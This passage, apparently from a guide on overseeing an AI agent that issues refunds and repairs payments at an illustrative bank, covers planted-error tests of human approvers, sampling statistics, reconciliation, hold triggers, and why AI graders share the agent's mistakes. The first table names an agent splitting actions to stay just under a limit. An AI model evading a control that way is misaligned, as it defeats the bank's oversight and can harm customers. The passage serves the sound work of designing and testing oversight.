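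The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A bank can't tell from published detection rates how well its own approvers perform, so it has to measure their performance itself.

### Signs that approval is failing

The bank can use its own records to detect several problems before any formal test. The table covers two failures of human approval and two ways errors can get past the automated checks.

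| Failure | How it shows in the records | What the bank can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers see only the agent's summary | They rarely open the customer's instruction | Show the instruction beside the payment message |
| Approvers agree by reflex | They approve nearly everything within seconds | Cut the number of approvals and shorten sessions |
| The agent splits actions to stay under a limit | Refunds cluster just below $100, or one customer receives several | Apply limits to totals |
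| The automated checker uses the agent's model | It almost never disagrees with the agent, but people find errors | Use exact rules or a different model |

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of whether approvers are checking carefully, because if the agent repairs 98% of payments correctly, a perfect approver would approve 98%. The time they take is better evidence. If approvers spend eight seconds on each of the 500 large repairs, about 67 minutes a month instead of 50 hours, they cannot have compared the payments with the customers' instructions.

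Approvers who take their time may still miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI systems' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while the agents work. Approvers may also lose the knowledge they need if they stop repairing payments themselves. The bank could have them repair some payments by hand each week. This would also preserve a manual fallback in case the bank had to suspend the agent.

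### Measuring detection with planted errors

A planted-error test measures what approvers catch, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Second-line testers put repairs with known errors into the approval queue and count how many the approvers reject. The test also needs planted repairs without errors, because otherwise an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the testers at the illustrative bank plant 60 errors and the approvers catch 45. The estimated detection rate is 75%, but another 60 errors might give a somewhat different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

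(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.75), n is the number planted (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 0.735 plus or minus 0.107, or 63% to 84%. If the agent gets ten of the 500 large repairs wrong each month, approvers who catch errors at a rate in that range would let through about two to four, each worth at least $50,000.

The testers should plant several types of error, because a serious weakness on one type may not show in the average. In this invented breakdown, the approvers do well on two types and badly on the third.

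| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong country | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Wrong amount | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Changed payee | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

Twenty errors of each type give only rough estimates, but even the top of the range for changed payees is too low for payments that are hard to recover. The bank could have the payment system block every change of payee until someone records a call to the customer.

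Planting all 60 errors in one month would make the queue noticeably worse than usual, and the approvers might become more careful. Planting ten a month for six months would be more realistic, but the bank would wait longer for the result. The errors should also resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* warns, citing Kumar and colleagues, that planted defects can overstate detection. Testers can reduce this problem by copying mistakes the agent has already made.

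The bank must also make sure that a planted payment cannot go out if someone approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. This method suits a bank less well, because the approver would see one payment while the system released another, and the record of the approval would be false. Test payments from fictitious customers whose accounts hold no money would be safer. The payment system can give these payments hidden identifiers and send them to a dead end after approval, with a separate block at release in case that fails.

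The testers should first run the whole procedure in a copy of the system with no connection to the payment network. During the live test, they should check daily that no planted payment has reached the ledger or an outgoing file. The fictitious customers' phone numbers should connect to a tester, because a careful approver may call to confirm a change of payee.

Payment operations has to know about the test, but only the second-line testers should know which payments are planted. It is fairer to tell approvers that tests happen occasionally. This may make them more careful, in which case the measured rate applies only while the bank continues the tests.

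The bank can run the same planted errors through the automated checks in the copy of the system, where thousands of trials cost little. Comparing the results would show how many errors the approvers catch that the software misses. Catching those errors is the main reason to pay for the approvers' time.

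## Sampling completed actions in the first and second lines

At the illustrative bank, people approve the 500 largest payment repairs each month and perhaps 250 smaller ones. Nobody sees the rest of the agent's 100,000 actions before they take effect. The bank has to read a sample of them afterwards to estimate how many mistakes got past the automated checks.

The deploying team samples to find mistakes quickly and correct them. Its quality reviewers might read 30 actions a day, reverse incorrect refunds, ask other banks to return misdirected payments, and tell the engineers what went wrong. Second-line testers sample to judge whether the first line's controls work and whether its reported error rate is believable. They might read a few hundred actions each quarter.

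The daily samples add up to about 900 actions a month, probably more than the testers read, but they can't replace an independent test of the team's own results.

### Building the sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list of actions from which the bank draws a sample. The agent's log is the most convenient list, but it may be incomplete. Suppose the log holds 100,000 actions for the month, while the ledger holds 100,400 entries made under the agent's login. No sample from the log, however large, can include the other 400.

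Those 400 entries are unlikely to be typical. If a connection drops while the agent is issuing a refund, the agent may submit it again, and the customer then receives two refunds while the log shows one. If all 400 were duplicates, about 0.4% of the agent's actions would be wrong even if every logged action were right.

Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales might sample shipping documents instead. Similarly, a bank looking for refunds that the agent wrongly refused would have to sample customers' complaints, because a refusal leaves no entry in the ledger.

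Operations staff outside the deploying team build the sampling frame by matching the log to the ledger entry by entry, using the transaction number, account and amount. Comparing totals is not enough, because the log and the ledger could each hold 100,000 entries even if 200 logged actions never reached the ledger and 200 ledger entries were missing from the log.

Entries that appear only in the ledger or only in the log both belong in the sampling frame. A ledger-only entry may be a duplicate, and a log-only entry may be a refund the agent promised a customer but never paid. Reading all 400 extra entries would take 40 hours at six minutes each, which seems worthwhile the first time such a gap appears. After that, the staff can fix the cause and sample the rest.

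Second-line testers should repeat the matching for their own sample, using data they extract themselves from the payment system and ledger. The sampling frame should also record which versions of the language model and the agent's instructions produced each action, so that the bank can separate actions taken before an update from those taken after it.

### Dividing the frame into classes

A class is a group of actions that the bank wants to assess separately. Refunds and repairs should be in different classes because they follow different rules and do different kinds of damage when they go wrong. Repairs that a person approved should be separate from those that nobody saw, since an error in an approved repair is also an error by the approver.

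The OCC's examiner booklet *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) gives an example of sampling without this separation. Examiners draw 31 loans from three sales channels in proportion to each channel's size. They find no errors in the 26 loans from the first two channels and two in the five from the third. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 20%, but only for the three channels together. To learn the third channel's rate, they have to draw a new sample from it.

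Some actions may be too important to check only by sampling. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk that a sample would miss an error. A bank might likewise have a reviewer reread every repair above $1 million.

Each extra class adds work because it needs a sample large enough to support its own conclusion. The illustrative bank could start with refunds, smaller repairs and approved repairs, and add a class when reviewers find that one kind of action goes wrong unusually often.

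### Choosing the sample size

Suppose the bank wants evidence that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, each randomly drawn refund would be right with probability 0.99, and all n refunds in a sample would be right with probability 0.99^n. For 299 refunds, this is just under 5%. If the bank checks 299 random refunds and finds no errors, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%, meaning that a clean sample would have a less than 5% chance of occurring if the rate were 1% or higher.

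In general, let p be the error rate the bank wants to rule out and C the confidence it wants. The bank needs enough actions that a clean sample would have a probability of at most 1 − C if the rate were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The OCC gives its examiners this formula. At 95% confidence, it produces these sizes.

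| Error rate that a clean sample supports | Actions to review | Hours at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | about 3 |
| Under 5% | 59 | about 6 |
| Under 1% | 299 | about 30 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300 |

The formula does not depend on the number of actions in the class, so a bank with ten times as many refunds would need the same 299. For a small class, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. When the calculation accounts for class size, 225 clean items are enough to support a rate under 1% for the 500 large repairs.

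The formula also shows why each class of action needs its own sample. Suppose the bank draws one sample of 299 from all 99,500 actions below the $50,000 approval threshold and finds no errors. About 270 of the 299 would be refunds and 29 would be repairs. The full sample supports an overall error rate under 1%, but 29 clean repairs support only a rate under about 10% for repairs. As many as 950 of the 9,500 smaller repairs could be wrong each month without contradicting the overall result, because 950 errors are less than 1% of 99,500 actions. To support a rate under 1% for repairs, the bank has to read 299 of them.

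Errors in the sample raise the upper limit the bank can put on the true error rate. One error in 299 refunds is a sample rate of 0.33%, but according to the OCC's tables the true rate could be as high as 1.58%, or 1,422 refunds a month. The limit rises to 2.09% with two errors and 3.48% with five. A manager who sees 0.33% in a report may well assume that the bank has met a 1% target, but the evidence doesn't support that.

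Even an agent that meets the target will often fail to produce a sample with no errors. If 0.4% of its refunds are wrong, about 70% of samples of 299 will contain at least one error. To have a good chance of showing that such an agent's error rate is under 1%, the testers would need to read about 1,050 refunds, which would take 105 hours. That sample could contain up to five errors and still support the conclusion, and the agent would stay within that limit about three times in four. The bank may want a statistician for this kind of work. The GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of US federal bodies, says auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist when they use complex statistical concepts.

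Testing whether the deploying team's reported error rate is believable takes less work. Suppose the team reports that 0.4% of refunds are wrong. If that rate is correct, a random sample of 299 refunds would contain four or more errors only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, it would contain that many about 85% of the time. The second-line testers could therefore decide in advance to dispute the team's figure if they find four or more errors. Finding fewer would make a rate as high as 2% unlikely, though it would not prove that 0.4% is right.

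Mortgage lending has a more prescriptive rule. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, requires them to review a random sample of completed loans every month. Its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) lets a lender review 10% of its loans or draw a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision. Neither option suits the illustrative agent well, because reading 10% of its actions would take 1,000 hours a month, and the statistical sample's margin of two percentage points is too wide to distinguish an error rate of 0.4% from one of 2%.

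The bank should set the target rate and the confidence level before it draws the sample. The OCC forbids its examiners to change either afterwards. Examiners who want to look at more items must draw a new sample, because someone who keeps adding items until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a bad process.

### Selecting actions at random and by risk

To select actions at random, the person drawing the sample assigns a number to every action in the class and has a computer randomly pick as many numbers as the sample needs. The OCC advises examiners to save the picked numbers immediately because a spreadsheet may generate new ones whenever someone opens it. A saved list also lets a tester confirm later that nobody replaced an awkward case with an easier one.

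Taking every hundredth action is simpler, but the OCC allows this only after examiners shuffle the list. If the agent handled the same kind of refund at the start of every batch of 100, a sample from an unshuffled list could contain only that kind of refund.

Reviewers can find more errors by looking where they expect them. In an invented example, 1,800 of the month's 90,000 refunds are wrong, and 1,000 of those are among the 5,000 refunds to customers who had already received one that month. A random sample of 100 refunds would contain about two errors, while a sample of 100 repeat refunds would contain about 20. A team that wants to correct mistakes and learn their causes would therefore find about ten times as many by sampling the repeat refunds.

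But reviewers can't use a sample of only repeat refunds to estimate how many refunds are wrong overall. Applying its 20% error rate to all 90,000 refunds would give 18,000 errors, ten times the true number. If the engineers fixed the problem with repeat refunds, reviewers would find no errors in such a sample and might conclude that the agent was working, although 800 other refunds were still wrong every month.

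For this reason, the OCC does not let examiners estimate an error rate from items they chose by judgment. They may report only what they found, such as five errors in 24 loans. Fannie Mae requires lenders to select some loans by risk, but it calculates the defect rate from the random sample, and the risk-based selections cannot replace that sample.

The bank can get some of the benefits of both by sampling at random from the 5,000 repeat refunds and separately from the other 85,000, then estimating the errors in each group and adding them together. In the example, 20% of 5,000 is 1,000, and about 0.94% of 85,000 is 800, which gives the correct total of 1,800. The PCAOB has auditors combine groups in the same way. The method works only if the sample within each group is random, so it can't include cases that a reviewer picked because they looked suspicious.

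At the illustrative bank, the 30 actions reviewed each day could be chosen at random. Reviewers could also add suspicious cases, which they would report separately. The second line's quarterly samples should be random too, with a separate risk-based review when testers suspect a particular weakness.

### Grading the sample

A reviewer grades each action by checking the original records against the test standard, the written criteria for whether an action was right. For a fee refund, the standard might require that the bank charged the fee, that its policy entitled the customer to a refund, that the amount matched, and that the bank had not already refunded the fee.

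Reviewers should count different kinds of error separately. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners test 230 mortgages against three consumer laws. They find two violations of one law, one of another and none of the third, and they write a separate conclusion for each law. If a bank counted refunds of the wrong amount together with refunds to the wrong customer, the total would be hard to use, because the errors have different causes and one is much more serious.

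Sometimes the records a reviewer needs are missing. For example, nobody can tell whether a customer asked for a refund if the call recording is gone. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor testing a control ordinarily counts such cases as failures and considers why the records are missing, rather than dropping the cases or drawing replacements. If six recordings are missing from a sample of 299, a report of no errors would be misleading.

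The second line should also test the grading by reperformance, which means redoing a check from the original records without seeing the first reviewer's result. Mortgage lenders do something similar when they pay an outside firm to review their loans. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* states that the lender must recheck 10% of the firm's work each month for missed or incorrect findings.

If the illustrative bank's testers regraded 10% of the team's 900 monthly reviews, they would read 90 actions in nine hours. Even if the reviewers had marked all 90 as correct and the testers agreed, at 95% confidence the reviewers might still be missing errors in up to 3.3% of the actions they pass, about eight times the team's reported error rate of 0.4%. Regrading 90 actions can expose careless reviewers, but it can't confirm the error rate. The testers need their own larger sample to do that, which also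 guards against any problem with how the team selected its cases.

### How quickly a daily sample catches a new fault

Suppose an update to the agent's language model raises its error rate to 2%. The agent takes about 3,317 of the 99,500 actions below the approval threshold each day, so it would get about 66 wrong daily. A random daily sample of 30 would contain at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The average wait for an error to appear in a sample is one divided by this probability, or 2.2 days, by which time the agent would have taken about 146 wrong actions.

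| Actions reviewed each day | Hours a month | Chance of an error in a day's sample | Average wait | Wrong actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 18% | 5.5 days | about 363 |
| 30 | 90 | 45% | 2.2 days | about 146 |
| 100 | 300 | 87% | 1.2 days | about 76 |

Spreading the reviews over the month can greatly reduce the number of wrong actions the agent takes before reviewers find the fault. Reviewing ten actions a day takes about as much work as reviewing one sample of 299 at the end of the month. Reviewers would almost certainly find the fault in the monthly sample, but if the update came just after the last sample, the agent could take nearly 2,000 wrong actions first. Increasing the daily sample from 30 to 100 helps less, because the agent takes about 66 wrong actions on the first day even if the reviewers find one that evening.

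The wait can be longer than the average. Five daily samples of 30 have about a one in 20 chance of all being clean, and the agent would have taken about 330 wrong actions by then. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every error they read. If they recognized only three-quarters, the average wait would rise to 2.7 days and the number of wrong actions to about 182. Some errors will go undetected however large the sample is, because of how the team selects or grades its cases.

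A fault may also affect only one class. If the team sampled the 30 actions in proportion to each class's volume, only about three would be repairs. A fault that made 2% of smaller repairs wrong would then take 17 days to find on average, by which time the agent would have misdirected or spoiled about 108 payments. Reviewing ten repairs a day would cut the number of affected payments to about 35. The team should therefore review more repairs than a proportional sample would include, and weight the results when it calculates an overall rate.

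A single error is weak evidence of a new fault. If the agent's usual error rate is 0.4%, about 11% of daily samples will contain an error even when nothing has changed. A team that suspended the agent at the first error would do so about every nine days, and would probably soon start to ignore the rule.

A better response is to correct the error, look for its cause, and read another random sample of 200 refunds the same day. If the true error rate had risen to 2%, that sample would contain three or more errors about 76% of the time, compared with about 5% at the usual rate. The extra reading takes 20 hours, so several people would have to share it. It could be unnecessary if the cause is obvious. For example, a reviewer who finds that the agent has started refunding a fee the bank no longer charges can immediately search for every similar refund.

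### Reviewing every action automatically

Software can review all 100,000 actions, so a bank may ask why it still needs samples. The software should make every comparison it can before an action takes effect, but some evidence appears only later. The supplier's bank may return a payment, a customer may complain again after a refund, or a pattern may emerge across hundreds of accounts. A second language model can also reread each case overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

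Automated review helps most with speed. If an update raises the error rate to 2% and the review catches only one in ten wrong actions, it would still flag its first genuine error after about ten wrong actions on average, or less than four hours. This assumes that its misses are random, which they won't be if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

Reviewing every completed action removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the reviewer may still fail to recognize an error. The PCAOB notes that human auditors may examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement. Samples are therefore still useful for measuring what an automated reviewer misses.

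Suppose the software flags 1,000 of the month's 90,000 refunds, and reviewers find that 300 of those flagged are wrong. (These figures are also invented.) The bank now knows about 300 errors, but nothing about the 89,000 refunds that the software passed. It could draw a random sample of those.

| Clean sample from the 89,000 passed refunds | Most errors that the software could have missed | Share of all errors that it caught |
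|---|---|---|
| 299 | about 890 | at least 25% |
| 2,995 | about 89 | at least 77% |

With 299 clean refunds, the bank can't rule out that the software catches only one error in four. Showing that it catches at least three in four would take 300 hours of reading. Planted errors can provide some of this evidence with less reading.

The bank could also use the software's results to improve its samples, checking a larger share of the refunds the software rated doubtful than of those it passed easily. The bank should still sample the second group, because that is where it would find mistakes that the agent and the software share.

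### Returning a class to prior approval

When a sample contains too many errors, the bank may need people to approve the affected actions before they take effect. It should set this limit in advance, because a team that has promised savings may otherwise find reasons to wait for more evidence.

Mortgage lenders again provide a model. According to Fannie Mae's *QC Self Assessment Worksheet* (2025), senior management should set a target defect rate for the random sample, at least for the most severe defects, and document the reasons. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank's thresholds could reflect the consequences of a mistake, the normal variation in results, and how fast the agent changes. The bank may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, because an average error rate is a poor guide to them. For example, the bank should respond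 to one smaller repair that sends $49,000 to a stranger, even if the other 9,499 are right.

The table gives possible triggers for the illustrative bank. The thresholds are invented.

| Finding | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller repair reaches the wrong recipient | Hold similar repairs for approval the same day | Payment operations |
| Three or more errors in a follow-up sample of 200 refunds | Hold the affected kind of refund for approval, or restore the agent's previous version | Head of the deploying team, or the second line if the team does not act |
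| Four or more errors in the second line's sample of 299 refunds | Dispute the reported rate and examine how the team samples | Second line |
| More than 50 unmatched entries in a day's reconciliation | Suspend the agent until staff can explain them | Operations staff who run the reconciliation |

The deploying team should usually give the order to return an agent's work to prior approval, because it owns the risk and sees the errors first. The second line also needs the power to give this order, in case the team hesitates. This power is closer to approving a limit than to approving individual payments, so it compromises the testers' independence less than approving payments would. Neither the OCC nor the PRA specifies who may give the order.

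The restriction should be harder to lift than to impose. A quality reviewer who finds a serious error should be able to get similar actions held within minutes, even late on a Friday. Before lifting the hold, the bank could require the deploying team to explain the cause, show that it has fixed it, and present a clean random sample to the second line.

The main difficulty is staffing. Sending all 9,500 smaller repairs back for approval would take about six full-time employees, and the bank might find them by moving staff for a few weeks. Sending back all 90,000 refunds would take about 56, which the bank presumably no longer has. Too few approvers would either rush or leave customers waiting. One pillar of the OCC's framework concerns whether a bank can contain an agent's failure while its critical business continues.

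The bank therefore needs narrower responses for refunds. It could hold only the kind of refund that went wrong, lower the limit on automatic refunds from $100 to $40, or restore the previous version of the agent. Restoring the old version is fastest if the bank has kept it, but if the bank rents its language model, the vendor may have withdrawn the version that the old agent used. The bank should test these responses before it needs them, for example by holding one kind of refund for a day and measuring how long the queue gets.

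Holding an agent's future actions does not help customers it has already treated wrongly. The OCC tells examiners who find a possible systemic problem to consider whether the bank should review past transactions. Once reviewers have identified the cause, they can stop sampling and search for every case that matches it. They should not calculate an error rate from the unfinished sample.

### Sampling again after a change

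A sample supports conclusions only about the period it came from. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners limit their population to loans made in the last six months because the bank changed its controls six months ago. Giving an agent a new language model or new instructions is a comparable change, so a clean sample from before the change is little evidence about the agent's actions after it.

On the first day after an update, the team could read 149 random refunds in about 15 hours. If the update had made 2% of refunds wrong, this sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. By the end of the first week, the team could read 299 and start reporting a new error rate. People would approve the first 200 repairs, as they would after any model update.

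Frequent changes make this sampling time-consuming. If engineers rewrote the instructions every week and the team read 299 refunds each time, the team would spend about 120 hours a month reading. Grouping the edits into one monthly release would save about 90 of those hours, but if the error rate then rose, it would be harder to tell which edit was responsible. A reasonable compromise would be to take a smaller sample for minor edits and a full one when their number reaches a limit. The PRA suggests linking the triggers for a new validation to the amount of model risk the board is willing to accept, and the bank could set this limit in the same way.

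A vendor may also update a model without telling the bank. The deploying team can't schedule a fresh sample for a change it doesn't know about, so it needs to keep reading its 30 random actions every day, even when nothing seems to have changed.

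## Why the deploying team's samples miss its own errors

Quality reviewers who read 30 random actions a day will eventually find almost any kind of error they can recognize. But every team has blind spots, kinds of error its reviewers can't find however many actions they read.

Suppose the illustrative bank's policy allows each customer one goodwill refund in any 12 months. The deploying team takes this to mean one per calendar year. It writes that reading into the agent's instructions and later into its reviewers' test standard. The agent gives a customer one refund in November and another in February, and the reviewer marks the second one correct.

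In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 refunds, 12 are wrong. Four contain errors that the team recognizes, such as a wrong amount, and eight break the 12-month rule. The reviewers find only the four, so the team reports an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1.2%. If the sample is typical, the agent gets 1,080 of the month's 90,000 refunds wrong, but the team would estimate only 360.

### Why a larger sample does not help

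Let e be the share of actions that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the reviewers would recognize. As the sample grows, the error rate they report approaches e × d, which here is 1.2% × ⅓, or 0.4%. If e and d are instead measured for a single type of error, the chance of finding at least one case of it in n random actions is 1 − (1 − ed)ⁿ. If the reviewers never recognize that type, d is zero, so the chance is zero however large n is.

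| Refunds read | Hours | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong refunds marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 0.16% to 1.02% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.29% to 0.54% | 80 |
| 90,000 | 9,000 | 360 | None, because the team read every refund | 720 |

Reading a larger sample makes the team more certain of a wrong figure. Even the interval from the smallest sample excludes the true rate of 1.2%.

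The deploying team's samples can miss errors because the team's standard is mistaken, but also because the sampling frame is incomplete, as with the duplicate refunds that appear only in the ledger. A larger sample doesn't help in either case.

Reviewers may also grade the agent's work against its own summary instead of the original records. If the agent checks only this year's refunds, misses an older one, and writes "no earlier goodwill refund", the new refund will look justified. A reviewer who compares it only with the summary will always pass the case.

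An AI grader that shares the agent's misreading will repeat it wherever that kind of case occurs, even if it grades all 90,000 refunds.

Incentives can also hide errors. A reviewer whose boss has promised savings may notice a questionable refund and give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Reviewers who excuse half of the errors they notice will probably still excuse half in a sample ten times as large.

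Incentives need a different remedy from the other causes, which are all forms of ignorance. A bonus for accuracy won't help a reviewer who sincerely believes the wrong rule, and training won't help one who knows the right rule but is afraid to report a breach. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which problem a team has, because the team reports 0.4% in both cases.

### Estimating the errors that both reviews missed

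Second-line testers now regrade the same 1,000 refunds, using the bank's policy and the customers' account histories. They find nine errors, including three of the four the team found. The table shows all 12 errors, including two that both groups missed and the bank would not know about.

| | Testers found | Testers missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team found | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Team missed | 6 | 2 | 8 |
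| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The bank can estimate the total with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. If the first review finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is 4 × 9 ÷ 3, or 12. The testers found three of the four known errors, which suggests that they catch about 75% of all errors. If the nine errors they found are 75% of the total, the total is 12.

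If the testers had used the team's standard, they would have accepted all eight breaches of the 12-month rule and might have found only three errors, all among the four already known. The estimate would then be 4 × 3 ÷ 3, or 4, which would seem to confirm the team's 0.4%. A second reading with the same standard can therefore give the bank false confidence.

The method depends on several assumptions:

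- Both groups grade the same actions in the same state. If the team has already reversed a wrong refund, the testers must not see the reversal.
- Every case that either group counts is a real error, and the bank can tell when both have found the same one.
- Neither group's results influence the other's.
- The testers are as likely to catch the errors that the team missed as the ones it found.

The last assumption holds in the example, because the testers caught 75% of both groups of errors: three of the four the team found and six of the eight it missed. In practice, an error that is hard for one reviewer to catch is often hard for another. If the testers had caught all four of the easy errors but only four of the other eight, the estimate would be 4 × 8 ÷ 4, or 8, instead of the actual 12. The method therefore tends to underestimate the total, and it cannot reveal a type of error that both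 standards accept.

With so few errors, the estimate is also very uncertain. The testers caught three of the team's four errors, which gives a Wilson interval of 30% to 95% for their detection rate. The sample could therefore contain between ten errors, the number already found, and about 30. If the testers had caught only two of the team's four, the estimate would have risen to 18.

The 1.2% is an estimate, and the bank shouldn't report it as a measurement. But the bank can reject 0.4% without the formula, because the two groups together have confirmed ten different errors in 1,000 refunds, a rate of at least 1.0% in that sample. If the groups repeated the exercise on 10,000 refunds and got proportionate results, the estimate would narrow to roughly 105 to 150 errors, but the work would take the testers 1,000 hours.

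### Three people with the same misunderstanding

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but paid them about $900 million, a clear example of ignorance. The trial court found in 2021 that the bank's software could pay the interest only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff therefore had to direct the principal to an internal account, which required setting three fields.

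One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that setting one field was enough to hold back the principal, so it went out with the interest. The software warned that money would leave, but the warning didn't include the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

Some lenders kept the money and won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the decision on September 8, 2022. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that became public between 2014 and the appeal. The count doesn't show how many involved a shared misunderstanding, or how many similar mistakes never became public.

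The Revlon checks were approvals before payment, but sampling after payment can fail for the same reason. A reviewer who believed that one field was enough would also have passed the payment the next morning, and so would ten more reviewers with the same training.

A reviewer who didn't understand the software would still have caught the error by checking whether the amount leaving the bank equaled the interest due. Test standards for agents should likewise require reviewers to check results. Reviewers can expose the deploying team's mistake by checking whether the customer received another goodwill refund in the previous 12 months, but not by checking whether the agent followed its instructions.

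### How often AI models make the same mistakes

An AI grader costs little and isn't subject to pressure from a manager, but it is useful only if it is right when the agent is wrong. Research on language models suggests that this happens less often than the models' accuracy would imply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice exam questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have matched a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

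The researchers then used some of the models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they would have given the same one. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company. Shared mistakes are enough to produce this pattern, even without favoritism.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges. Three leading models from different companies picked the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean they always failed together. Pairs of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

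These figures imply that when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. If the same pattern held for refunds and the agent made 12 errors, a grader from another company would catch about five of them, compared with 11 if its errors were unrelated to the agent's.

Adding more graders of the same kind helps less than it seems. Hossain and colleagues convert a panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

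n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. This number measures how much independent information the panel provides, not how accurate its majority vote will be. On a second dataset, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

A different type of AI system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to watch for the likely cause, possibly because every AI judge read the criteria literally while the human raters applied unwritten conventions. A bank's test standard may well depend on similar conventions.

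None of these experiments involved bank records. When an agent's mistake comes from a failed lookup, a grader that retrieves the account history itself has a good chance of catching it. The research is more relevant to refunds that depend on interpreting a customer's complaint or an ambiguous policy. Language models have no careers to protect, so the errors they share are more like ignorance than a response to incentives, but the team that chooses the grader and writes its instructions does have an incentive.

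### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

The best experimental evidence on incentives comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

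Half the plants kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' results.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new arrangements cut false reports by about 80%. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

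Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, so the firms evidently had reasons not to report pollution at the plants that did choose and pay them.

The 29% is not a forecast for a bank. A plant could replace an auditor who reported too much pollution, and the usual fee was so low that some auditors probably never took the measurements. A bank's quality reviewers receive a salary and have less to gain from a false report. The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

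Duflo and colleagues also mention a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. This is closer to a bank's situation because both teams worked for the same firm. The surveillance team may have had better information or methods, so incentives are only one possible explanation.

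The illustrative bank could copy the unannounced remeasurements by having second-line testers regrade a random fifth of the deploying team's reviews instead of a tenth. The testers could also look for results that cluster just below a limit. For example, three errors in a follow-up sample of 200 refunds trigger a hold. If the true error rate were 0.4%, about 14% of such samples would contain exactly two errors, so the testers should investigate if half of the team's samples do.

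The comparison of auditors under two systems also suggests a way to tell whether reviewers miss errors because of their incentives or because they don't know the rule. The bank could give the team's reviewers a set of refunds from another department, with known errors of the same types, and promise not to count the results against anyone. Reviewers who catch errors there but pass the same types in their own team's sample are probably responding to incentives, while those who miss them in both probably don't know the rule.

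### A business that controlled its own scrutiny

Wells Fargo had both problems at once. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. Some had opened accounts without customers' permission, often under pressure to meet sales goals. For the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), lawyers for its independent directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

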